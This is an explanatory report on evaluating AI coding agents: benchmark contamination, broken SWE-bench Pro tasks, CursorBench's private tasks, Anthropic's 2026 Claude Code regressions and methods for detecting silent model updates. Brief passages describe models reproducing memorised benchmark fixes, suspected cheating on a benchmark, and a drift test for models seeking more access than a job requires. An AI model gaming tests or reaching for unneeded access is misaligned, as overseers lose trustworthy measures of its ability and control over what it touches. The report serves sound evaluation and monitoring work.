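OpenAI then looked for memorised answers more widely. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and had it question three other models over 15 turns, while a judge model labelled how much they revealed. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a third fix from little more than the task's ID number. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the tasks each model had memorised, so readers can't correct the scores for memorisation.

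Memorised fixes can also make an agent look more consistent than it is, as leaked answers could on GAIA, and overly strict tests can make it look less consistent, as vague instructions did on τ-bench.

### What became of the replacements

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination. Within the year, OpenAI audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

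An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. When OpenAI reviewed these tasks, researchers working with AI agents judged 200 broken, and a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The true figure could be higher, because tasks that the filter missed were not reviewed as closely.

A model can still pass a broken task. The best model scored 80.3%, which is about 587 tasks. The researchers called 200 tasks broken, leaving 531 others, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, but the researchers counted this as the main fault in only about 30. The model therefore also passed at least 26 with other main faults, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

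SWE-bench-Live, which researchers at Microsoft started in 2025, reduces contamination by collecting recent GitHub issues, whose fixes are less likely to be in a model's training data. But its tests still come from the developers' original changes, so they can be too strict or too weak for the same reasons. Developers write these tests to check one particular solution, often after long discussions that the task description leaves out. OpenAI now hopes experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

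### How Cursor builds its benchmark

Cursor also takes its tasks from real work, but it uses a different source and grades them differently. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, describes a tool called Cursor Blame that traces committed code back to the request that produced it, so each request comes with a solution that a developer kept. Many of the tasks come from Cursor's private code base, so models are less likely to have seen them. Like Meta's Harvest, this method favours requests that an agent has already helped to complete.

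CursorBench's requests are short. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes one of Cursor's own models, gives their median length as 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public coding benchmarks. The reference solutions are much longer than those in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version, with a median of 181 changed lines compared with 7 to 10.

In one task, an engineer reports that a job ended with "failed after 3 attempts" even though the second and third attempts had succeeded. The engineer points the agent to 35 lines of code and the server logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the code looks correct. The cause is a bug in a build tool, which translated the code in a way that never cleared the error from the first attempt, so the error came back at the end. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an interview with the engineer who runs Cursor's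 tests, describes another task that consists of an error report and the word "fix". In a third, the user blames the wrong module for a problem, to test whether the agent will question the user.

Requests this vague have many valid solutions, so Cursor uses AI agents as graders. This avoids the `get_annotation` problem but introduces another source of error. Jain calls the grading reliable but doesn't say how often the graders agree with people, or how often they give the same grade when they regrade unchanged work. ShellBench's model grader sometimes gave unchanged work a different grade.

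Cursor runs the whole set several times and publishes the average, so its scores are less noisy than single-run scores but don't show how consistent an agent is. If Cursor also published how often each agent passed each task, readers could calculate pass^k.

Cursor checks the benchmark against experiments on live traffic, because an agent's work can pass a grader and still annoy the developer. In one experiment, it removed the agent's semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning, to see where developers needed it. The tool mattered most for questions about large code bases. Jain also reports that CursorBench's model rankings match these live measures more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do. Comparing a benchmark with live use is the right kind of check, but Cursor chose the measures and doesn't publish the data behind them.

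### What each version added

Jain reports that the size of the tasks roughly doubled between the first version and version 3, both in lines of code and in the average number of files. Longer changes aren't always harder, but the newer tasks also include different kinds of work, such as investigating server logs and running long experiments. Cursor's changelog lists what came next:

| Version | In use by | New tasks |
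|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | March 2026 | Editing, reorganising code, fixing bugs |
| 3.1 | May 2026 | Understanding a code base, finding bugs, planning, reviewing code |
| 3.2 | August 2026 | Following instructions, advanced use of tools |
| 4.0 | September 2026 | Long tasks, including investigations, managing jobs, working out what the user wants and keeping to a design |

Version 3.1 also improved the grading criteria for some editing tasks, so even an unchanged request could get a different verdict. Version 4.1 was out by late November.

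### One agent on two versions

Composer 2.5, another of Cursor's models, scored 63.2% on version 3.1 and 27.7% on version 4.0. Cursor's tables list some agents once for each level of reasoning effort, so a comparison is fair only if the settings match. Composer 2.5 has a single entry in each table, with no effort level. Its cost per token also differs by no more than 8% between the tables, which makes a hidden change of setting less likely. The tables don't show whether the harness changed.

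Claude Sonnet 5 appears in Cursor's tables for both versions at five effort levels, which gives a useful comparison:

| Agent | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 27.7% | 35.5 |
| Sonnet 5, max | 61.2% | 34.1% | 27.1 |
| Sonnet 5, extra high | 58.4% | 32.0% | 26.4 |
| Sonnet 5, high | 57.0% | 30.8% | 26.2 |
| Sonnet 5, medium | 54.9% | 28.0% | 26.9 |
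| Sonnet 5, low | 47.7% | 24.1% | 23.6 |

The new tasks are harder for both models, but Composer 2.5 lost about nine points more than Sonnet 5. Composer 2.5 beat Sonnet 5 at every setting on version 3.1, but scored below Sonnet 5 at the medium setting on version 4.0.

One possible reason is that Composer 2.5 didn't work much longer on the longer tasks. It used 14% more tokens per task than before, while Sonnet 5 used 40% to 60% more. Another is that Cursor may tune its models to the current version of CursorBench. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows that Cursor tracked results on CursorBench tasks while training Composer 2. That model's score fell from 61.3% on version 3 to 52.2% on version 3.1, while Kimi K2.5, the open model Cursor built it from, fell only from 36.0% to 31.9%. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but a company that uses a benchmark during development should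 expect its own models' scores to fall more than others' when the tasks change.

### Linking scores across versions

The simplest way to compare scores from two versions is to run old agents on the new tasks, as Cursor did with Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.8% on version 4.0 at maximum effort. Adding the 26 points that Sonnet 5 lost on average gives an estimate of 84% for version 3.1, while adding the 35.5 points that Composer 2.5 lost gives 93%.

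Adding points is crude, because an agent with 80% on the new version would end up above 100%. Exam boards often avoid this by fitting a common difficulty scale. In the simplest form, the Rasch model, an agent with ability *a* passes a task of difficulty *d* with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d))).

Rearranging this gives a − d = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is called the log-odds. If the new tasks are harder by the same amount for every agent, every agent's log-odds should fall equally. A rough test is to apply the formula to whole versions of the benchmark instead of single tasks. Sonnet 5's log-odds fell by 1.06 to 1.14 at all five effort levels, which fits closely, but Composer 2.5's fell by 1.50. On the log-odds scale, the estimate for Opus 5.5 on the old version is 80% if Sonnet 5's drop is used to link the versions and 86% if Composer 2.5's is used.

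The scale removes the impossible scores, but not the disagreement between the two links. It assumes that a task that is harder for one agent is harder for all of them, which isn't true of new kinds of work. The order of the leaders also changed between versions, so no single correction can turn the old scores into the new ones. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) gives their scores on version 3.2 as 70.8% for Grok 4.6, 70.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 67.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.0, Opus 5 had 46.6%, Sol 41.7% and Grok 41.4%. A better link would use the results of many different agents on each task, whereas Sonnet 5 at five effort levels is only one model.

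#### A shared core of tasks

Old agents aren't always available, so a tester can also keep some tasks the same in both versions. Suppose a shop tests its refund agent on 100 tasks in spring and keeps 40 of them in the autumn, replacing the other 60 with harder ones. It can no longer run the spring agent:

| Agent and version | 40 shared tasks | Other 60 tasks | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring agent, spring version | 70% | 60% | 64% |
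| Autumn agent, autumn version | 80% | 45% | 59% |

The overall score fell by five points, but the autumn agent did ten points better on the 40 shared tasks. With five trials per task and an intraclass correlation of 0.7, the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

The shop can also estimate how the spring agent would have done on the autumn version. The autumn agent's gain on the shared tasks is 0.54 in log-odds. Subtracting that gain, in log-odds, from the autumn agent's 45% on the new tasks gives an estimate of 32% for the spring agent. Combining this with the spring agent's 70% on the shared tasks gives an overall score of about 47%, compared with the autumn agent's 59%.

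This estimate fails if the gain on the shared tasks doesn't carry over to the new ones. If the shared tasks were simple refunds and the new ones were long disputes, the autumn agent might have improved only at refunds. The spring agent would then also have scored 45% on the new tasks, and 55% overall. The real gain would be four points instead of twelve.

Leaked answers can also distort scores on a small core. If the answers to four of the 40 shared tasks got into the new model's training data, and it would otherwise have failed them, its score on the core would rise by ten percentage points with no improvement in ability. Keeping the same tasks for years makes such a leak more likely. A core can also saturate, and then it shows no gain even if the new agent is much better. If the graders change, the shop must regrade the old agent's saved work.

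The safest plan is to combine the methods. The shop could keep a core set of tasks, replace a few of them each time, and run both the old and new agents on the updated set whenever the old agent still works.

#### Labelling what changed

Jain's article warns readers to compare scores only within one version, but even those scores may not be comparable. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, cited in LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), Cursor attributes part of that model's score on version 4.0 to improvements in the prompt and harness. An older agent tested on the same tasks before those improvements was at a disadvantage, even though its score has the same version number.

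Small version changes can also affect results. In Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the same model at the same effort level scores 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0 and 48.6% on 4.1, while its average cost per task rises from $6.01 to $10.19. The two-point gain alone could easily be noise, but the higher cost suggests that the difference between versions is not just chance.

A content hash, a short code calculated from a set of files, makes such changes harder to miss because in practice editing even one character produces a different code. RealVuln, a benchmark for finding security flaws in software, identifies its versions this way. If the hash also covers the graders, prompts and harness, two scores with the same hash come from the same test. The hash can't show whether a change made the test harder, and it doesn't cover a model that a provider updates on its own servers.

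### Private tasks and a company's own ranking

Critics object that outsiders can't check any of this. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes CursorBench as an internal quality-control tool that Cursor now uses in its marketing. Digital Applied's *CursorBench v3.1* (2026) points out that Cursor builds, runs and scores the benchmark that ranks its own model. Epoch AI lists CursorBench results but copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so its listing isn't an independent check.

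Cursor doesn't publish the number of tasks either, so readers can't work out the margin of error. For an agent that passes 60% of tasks, the standard error of a single run is about 5 points with 100 tasks and 2 points with 500. Grok 4.6 led CursorBench 3.2, 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, and Elon Musk announced this as first place. Cursor warns that small differences may not mean anything.

Cursor's conflict of interest has grown since CursorBench launched. Cursor sells its own models, although Anthropic's interview calls it an unusually neutral judge because it supports every major model. SpaceX has also bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Cursor now trains the Grok models jointly with SpaceXAI, so it ranks its owner's products against their competitors.

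There is little sign that Cursor has rigged the rankings. On version 3.1, Cursor's Composer 2.5 came just below GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort and above GPT-5.5 at lower levels. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports the same order on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, where GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's own Codex harness. Version 4.0 put Composer 2.5 in 73rd place out of 81 entries, an unlikely result if Cursor were rigging the rankings to promote its model. Subtler bias remains possible, since Cursor's engineers choose the tasks, write the grading criteria and tune the harness to models they know well.

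The main argument for keeping benchmark tasks private is contamination. Models could reproduce SWE-bench Verified fixes from memory because the fixes were public. OpenAI says it will invest in privately written benchmarks. Cursor has another reason for secrecy, since publishing its tasks would reveal its source code.

Keeping Cursor's code base private prevents outside companies from training on it, but is less effective at keeping it out of Cursor's own training data. A footnote in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that an earlier copy of the code base had accidentally gone into the model's training. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, so Cursor left that benchmark out of the announcement and removed the data for future models. About four months earlier, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* had said that the benchmark's tasks completely avoid contamination.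 Readers know about the mistake only because Cursor reported it.

Secrecy also makes faulty tasks harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified and Pro because it had the tasks, the tests and the reference solutions. Cursor's engineers look for problems too. When Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on version 3.1, they suspected cheating, read the records of its hardest tasks and found real solutions. But engineers are less likely to suspect a high score from a model they favour, and nobody outside Cursor can repeat the check.

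Cursor could answer much of the criticism without releasing its code. It could publish the number of tasks, the results for each task under an anonymous label, and a content hash of each version of the benchmark. It could also let an outside auditor inspect a random sample of tasks and grades under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could use the hash to confirm that these were the tasks behind the published scores and that Cursor had not swapped any after seeing the results.

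## Claude Code in spring 2026: three changes the tests did not catch

Well-chosen tasks are of limited use if the agent in the test differs from the one customers use. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that lowered the quality of its work for some users. At first, neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published on 23 April, traces the complaints to these changes:

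| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic lowers the default reasoning effort from high to medium |
| 26 March | A faulty update starts discarding Claude's reasoning in resumed sessions |
| 7 April | Anthropic restores high effort |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the fault in resumed sessions |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 and adds a length limit to Claude Code's instructions |
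| 20 April | Anthropic removes the length limit |
| 23 April | Anthropic publishes the postmortem and resets subscribers' usage limits |

All three changes were in the software around the models and left the models' weights, the numbers learned in training, unchanged. They also affected Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents. Customers who called the same models through Anthropic's API with their own harnesses did not have these problems.

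### What each change did

In February, Anthropic set the default reasoning effort for Claude Opus 4.6 to high, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic then switched the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An on-screen message announced the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. Some soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old setting after more complaints. According to VentureBeat, the changelog for 7 April listed the restored setting for API, cloud-platform, Team and Enterprise customers. It did not mention individual subscribers, who may have had to wait longer.

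The fault in resumed sessions came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with every request, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic keeps recently used text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, but the text drops out of the cache after a long pause. The company therefore decided to clear old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared the reasoning again on every later turn and kept only the latest block of it.

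Suppose a developer resumes a half-finished repair after lunch. Claude works out that one file must not change because another program depends on it. A few steps later, that reasoning is missing from its context, and Claude edits the file. Users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 noticed that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Because the reasoning was missing, requests also no longer matched the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some people hit their usage limits sooner than expected. Its engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

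Anthropic added the length limit because Opus 4.7 wrote much more than its predecessor. The new instruction limited Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. It also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each line did, and ran a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus models, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

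### Why the tests missed the problems

Anthropic's tests did show that lowering reasoning effort to medium made the agent slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, and the company judged this a good trade. But a small average loss can hide a large one on hard tasks. Suppose a quarter of tasks are hard, and the agent passes 50% of these and 90% of the others. If medium effort cuts the pass rate on hard tasks to 42% and doesn't affect the others, the average falls only from 80% to 78%. A developer who uses the agent only for hard tasks would see 58 failures in a hundred instead of 50.

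The bug in resumed sessions got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and staff who used the product every day. It appeared only after an hour's pause, which an ordinary benchmark task doesn't include. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company and changed how messages queued. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build, which implies that many had been using a different one. But using the public build would not have been enough to catch this bug, because the display change hid it even when engineers tested public builds.

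The length limit had passed several weeks of testing, and the suite Anthropic used at the time showed no regression. The company followed the usual advice to run a regression suite before changing an agent's instructions, but the suite was too narrow to detect this loss.

The changes overlapped, which made the complaints harder to interpret. Medium effort and the resumed-session fault were both active from 26 March to 7 April. During that time, a developer who used the default settings and left sessions idle could have had both problems, while one who had switched back to high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed neither. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

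### Tests that would have caught them, and their cost

For the change in effort, the cheapest test compares the two settings on hard tasks only. Under the assumptions from the earlier sample-size calculation (80% power, an intraclass correlation of 0.7 and $2.50 per trial), detecting the fall from 50% to 42% takes about 180 trials per setting and costs about $900. Detecting the two-point fall across the whole suite would cost nearly $10,000. Hard tasks usually take longer, but testing only them would still cost less at several times the price per trial. The result would not have settled whether the extra speed was worth the loss, which depends on what users want.

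The resumed-session fault needed a different kind of test. A program can start a session, move the clock forward by more than an hour, send at least two requests and inspect what Claude Code passes to the model. One request is not enough, because correct code also clears the old reasoning on the first request after the pause. Since the bug recurred on every turn, one short session would reveal it and cost a few dollars at most. The engineers would have to repeat the check with each combination of settings that customers use, because the display change could otherwise hide the bug again.

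Measuring success rates in resumed sessions would cost more but could catch faults nobody had thought to check for. If a fault cut the success rate in these sessions from 80% to 60%, about 80 trials per version would be enough to detect it, for about $400 in total. In a general suite where only one session in ten included a pause, the same fault would lower the score by just two points.

The obvious way to test the length limit is to run the same tasks with and without the new line. Detecting a three-point fall this way costs about $4,400. Testing every line of a 50-line prompt would cost about $112,000 for each model. At the usual 5% significance level, those tests would produce two or three false alarms even if every line were harmless. Anthropic can afford this. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's annualised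 revenue at $30 billion. Most companies would do better to test only the lines they change.

Removing one line at a time can also miss a problem that several lines cause together. Anthropic reports that the length limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. If a prompt contains two instructions to be brief, deleting only one may make no difference, so a team that suspects this has to remove both.

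Gradual release could have helped with all three changes, provided Anthropic measured the right thing. If 5% of users had received the faulty update first, engineers could have compared how often resumed sessions missed the cache in the two groups, and a few dozen sessions might have been enough to show a large difference. Lower effort doesn't produce a technical signal like cache misses, so they would have had to rely on users' ratings. Detecting a rise in bad ratings from 5% to 6% takes about 8,100 ratings from each group, which a product with many users could collect quickly. Giving the length limit to only half of Opus 4.7's users would have separated its effect from that of the new model. Gradual release takes longer, and some customers still get the worse version.

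### What the postmortem leaves open

Anthropic does not estimate how many people each change affected, or how much the lower effort and the resumed-session fault reduced success rates. It is also unclear whether the 3% drop means three percentage points or 3% of the original score, and how many tests the engineers ran before they found it. If they ran many, one could have shown a drop by chance, but this is much less likely because two models scored lower on the same test.

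Some of the complaints predate all three changes. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. VentureBeat reports that she found a decline starting in February, with the model reasoning less, stopping too early more often, and more often editing code before looking into the problem. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, pointed out in a Hacker News reply (as bcherny) that a February update had hidden the model's reasoning from the stored records, so an analysis of them could find less reasoning even if the model was thinking as much as before.

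That objection doesn't explain the changes in what the agent did. Cherny also named two changes that could have affected how much it reasoned, the lower effort setting and a 9 February change that let the model control how long it thought. The postmortem doesn't discuss the February change, so readers can't tell whether it contributed. In a commentary that shares the postmortem's title, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) concludes that two months of complaints had real causes in the harness, but the three changes account for only about seven weeks of that period.

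Users who hit their usage limits in late March may have done so because of the faulty update, a policy change, or both. On 26 March, the day of the update, Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster at peak times. It expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would otherwise have avoided.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately weakening its models to save computing power. The company denies this, and the postmortem is enough to explain much of what they saw, though it can't rule out other causes. Nolan reports that some customers distrusted the explanation because Anthropic had earlier implied that nothing was wrong. A week before the postmortem, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported the company as saying it had adjusted the default level of reasoning. That was true, but by then Anthropic had also found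 and fixed the fault in resumed sessions.

The decline was real, but some of the public evidence for it was poor. BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark called BridgeBench, announced that Opus 4.6 had lost 15 points and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened it. Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, noticed that the earlier result covered six tasks and the later one covered 30. On the six tasks in both, the score had fallen by 2.2 points, and most of that drop apparently came from a single result that BridgeMind had not repeated.

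### The serving faults of 2025

Anthropic had missed a drop in quality seven months earlier, although the causes were different. On 5 August 2025, a routing fault started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a long run of bad answers while others had none.

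Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally caused models to produce tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The other was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes dropped the top one. This error depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers had exposed the fault by removing an older workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem.

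Anthropic already ran benchmarks and released updates to small groups first. It says the tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults were also hard to detect because they affected a small share of requests. If 0.8% of trials went to the wrong servers and all of them failed, a score of 80% would fall by 0.64 points. Detecting that drop with separate tasks would take about 62,000 trials before the change and another 62,000 after it. Checking which server answered each request would have exposed the fault almost immediately. Similarly, inspecting Claude Code's requests would have revealed the missing reasoning in 2026.

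After these incidents, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous quality checks on the systems that serve customers. In 2026, it could immediately confirm that its API and serving systems were working properly. The new checks may have made this possible, though the company doesn't say so. The checks would not necessarily have covered Claude Code's harness, where the 2026 faults were.

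### What the daily trackers registered

The 2025 postmortem prompted MarginLab to start its daily test of Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying it always uses the latest public release. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* adds that MarginLab uses no harness of its own and records tokens, cost, running time and tool calls. Because the test runs the public release directly, it avoids the mismatch between Anthropic's internal builds and the public one.

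The tracker still seems to have missed the decline. On 6 April, with both the medium default and the resumed-session fault active, a Hacker News user reported that the tracker's status was "Nominal" (StanAngeloff, in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*). This is one person's reading on one day, but it fits the tracker's design. A benchmark that runs each task without pausing never triggers the resumed-session fault, which requires an hour's pause. If medium effort reduced performance as little as Anthropic's tests suggested, the drop would have been far below the 13.8 points the tracker needs to detect a change in a single day, and hard to see even in a month of results.

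The length limit was active for only four days, during which the tracker ran about 200 trials. In a sample that small, a change must be roughly seven points to be statistically significant. The limit was also introduced alongside a better model, Opus 4.7. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* gives typical SWE-bench Pro pass rates of about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7, so the 11-point gain would have hidden a three-point loss from the limit. Brown, who sells access to competing models, also reports that the pass rate later fell to about 52%, but does not give the cause.

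Trackers that use the API, such as AI Stupid Level, could not have detected any of the three changes. AI Stupid Level runs seven coding tasks every four hours and longer tests once a day. Its method for detecting slow declines is still useful for judging what a daily tracker can do. Each day, it calculates how far the score is below its running average, subtracts a tolerance of one point, and adds the result to a total. For coding and reasoning, it raises an alarm when the total has risen 30 points above its lowest level.

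A lasting three-point fall adds about two points a day, so the alarm should come after roughly 15 days. AI Stupid Level's *Methodology* reports a median of 15 to 18 days in simulations where the daily scores were fairly steady. The length limit would have been removed long before the alarm. The site has also had false alarms. It retracted 446 incidents from a separate hourly test because, until September 2026, that test raised an alarm at any 10% fall without checking whether it was significant.

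User ratings cover situations that fixed tasks leave out. *Introducing* (Benenson, 2026) presents Code Canary, which lets developers rate their own coding sessions and publishes the results. A developer who returned from lunch and found the agent forgetful could report it there, even though no benchmark included such a pause. But ratings also depend on mood and publicity, and in April 2026 many developers had already read that Claude was getting worse when they opened it.

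### What Anthropic promised to change

By the time it published the postmortem, Anthropic had built tools for reviewing changes to Claude Code's instructions and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. It promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the instructions, and to keep measuring the effects of lines by removing them. Outsiders cannot check most of these steps. A period without similar faults would be weak evidence that they worked, since the faults might not have recurred anyway.

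The company also plans to give its automatic code reviewer access to more of the related code. When engineers tried this on the changes that had caused the resumed-session fault, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew there was a bug to find, and the postmortem doesn't report how many false warnings the reviewer gives on sound code.

Gradual releases, longer trial periods and wider tests will apply to any change that could make Claude less capable in exchange for some other benefit. The switch to medium effort and the length limit were clearly changes of that kind. It is less clear whether the 26 March update was. It was meant to make resumed sessions cheaper and faster, and engineers who expected it to clear old reasoning only once might not have thought it needed the extra checks.

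## Silent updates: detecting change from outside the company

A *silent update* is a change to a deployed model or product that the provider does not announce. Anthropic could trace the Claude Code regressions because it had access to the software, change history and servers, but a company that uses a model through an API sees only the answers. If they get worse, the cause could be the provider, the company's own harness or chance.

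### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known study of such changes, now mostly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. To many users, this seemed to confirm that OpenAI had weakened the model.

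However, all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the Princeton reliability researchers, added 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so both were about equally bad. Chen and colleagues later added composites too, but still found that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about four in five such numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which makes them easy to recognize as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors.

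The coding results had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the June version scored 70%, compared with 52% for the earlier version. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, and argue that the study showed a change only in behaviour. But the formatting marks would still have broken a product that runs the model's output directly.

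Behaviour changes can also help an agent. In a ready-made harness that searched Wikipedia, GPT-4's share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one March trial, the model found the right answer, but the harness rejected it because it was in the wrong format.

Developers could choose between the March and June versions by name, so the study shows what an update can do but not how often providers update models silently. Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue, because developers can't build dependable software on a model that changes without documentation.

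### The disagreement rate and its baseline

Suppose the refund agent passes 80 of 100 tasks before and after an update, but ten tasks that used to pass now fail and ten that used to fail now pass. Accuracy is 80% both times, yet 20% of the tasks have changed verdict. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper on deploying language models, recommend reporting this disagreement rate after every update:

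D = Pr[outcome at t ≠ outcome at t+1].

The outcome can be a pass or fail, or a decision such as answering or escalating to a human. Abbas and colleagues note that a high rate isn't necessarily bad, because the new outcomes may be better. If the outcome records only the type of decision, the rate misses changes in what the agent says.

An agent can answer the same question differently even when it hasn't been updated, so the rate of changed answers between versions needs a baseline. Chen and colleagues measured one for GPT-3.5 on 1,506 opinion-poll questions. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% changed. Only a rate above the baseline counts as drift, and subtracting the average of the two baselines, 4.9%, leaves about 22 percentage points.

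That baseline applies only to GPT-3.5 on those questions. On a medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points between versions while 27.9% of its answers changed, but the study doesn't report how many answers change when the same version is rerun.

The subtraction has an exact meaning for pass/fail tasks. If the agent passes a task with probability p before the update and q after it, and trials are independent, then one trial from each version disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two trials of the old version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two of the new version with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these baselines from the first figure leaves

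(p − q)².

The excess disagreement is therefore the average squared change in the tasks' success rates. In the refund example, with an intraclass correlation of 0.7, each version would disagree with itself on about 10% of tasks. The excess is then 10 points, the same as if one task in ten had switched between always passing and always failing. With two trials per task for each version, the standard error is roughly 4 points, so the update probably changed something. If each version had disagreed with itself on 20% of tasks, there would be no sign of drift.

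The squaring makes the excess barely sensitive to small changes spread across many tasks. If every task's success rate falls by three points, the excess is only 0.09 points. The average score detects that kind of decline better, so a tester needs both measures.

### Stating the smallest detectable change

A report that finds no drift is informative only if it states how much drift the test could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this for tendencies such as seeking more access than a job requires. For that tendency, Kaplan wrote 30 questions and had another model rephrase each one six ways. Each tested model answers the whole set twice, so any difference between the two samples must be noise. Only two of 40 such comparisons were statistically significant, about what chance would produce.

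Kaplan reports the smallest drift that the test would detect with 80% power. On the access questions, this threshold was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for the same model with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B. On a separate set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Adding questions would lower these thresholds, but a better grader would barely help, because the grader contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability.

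To test the instrument, Kaplan trained the models on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, Qwen's share of acceptable answers on the access questions fell by 1.2 points with reasoning on, too little to detect, and by 30 points with reasoning off. A company that turns reasoning down in its deployed agent to save money therefore has to test with the same reasoning setting. The unmodified model's results also varied by up to 3 points between servers, so a baseline for normal variation taken from two runs on one server can be too low.

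Kaplan deliberately caused the drift in two small open models. The study shows that the instrument can detect a known change, but Kaplan did not test it on updates made by providers.

### An experiment that reversed within a month

In June 2026, an agent experiment gave the opposite result from the one in May, even though the model name was the same. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) studied agents that adapt to a grader's preferences. A DeepSeek model answered each question twice, once with a fixed prompt and once with one of 11 prompting strategies, which the software picked by weighted random choice. GPT-4o judged which answer was better, and the software then raised or lowered that strategy's weight.

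Liu measured how much practice on text tasks changed the agent's final weights on visual tasks. A score of 0 means no effect. Eight runs in May averaged 1.18 and ranged from 0.74 to 1.74. Eight runs in June all scored exactly 0. Liu requested the same dated version of GPT-4o both times, and concludes that the only plausible explanation is a silent update.

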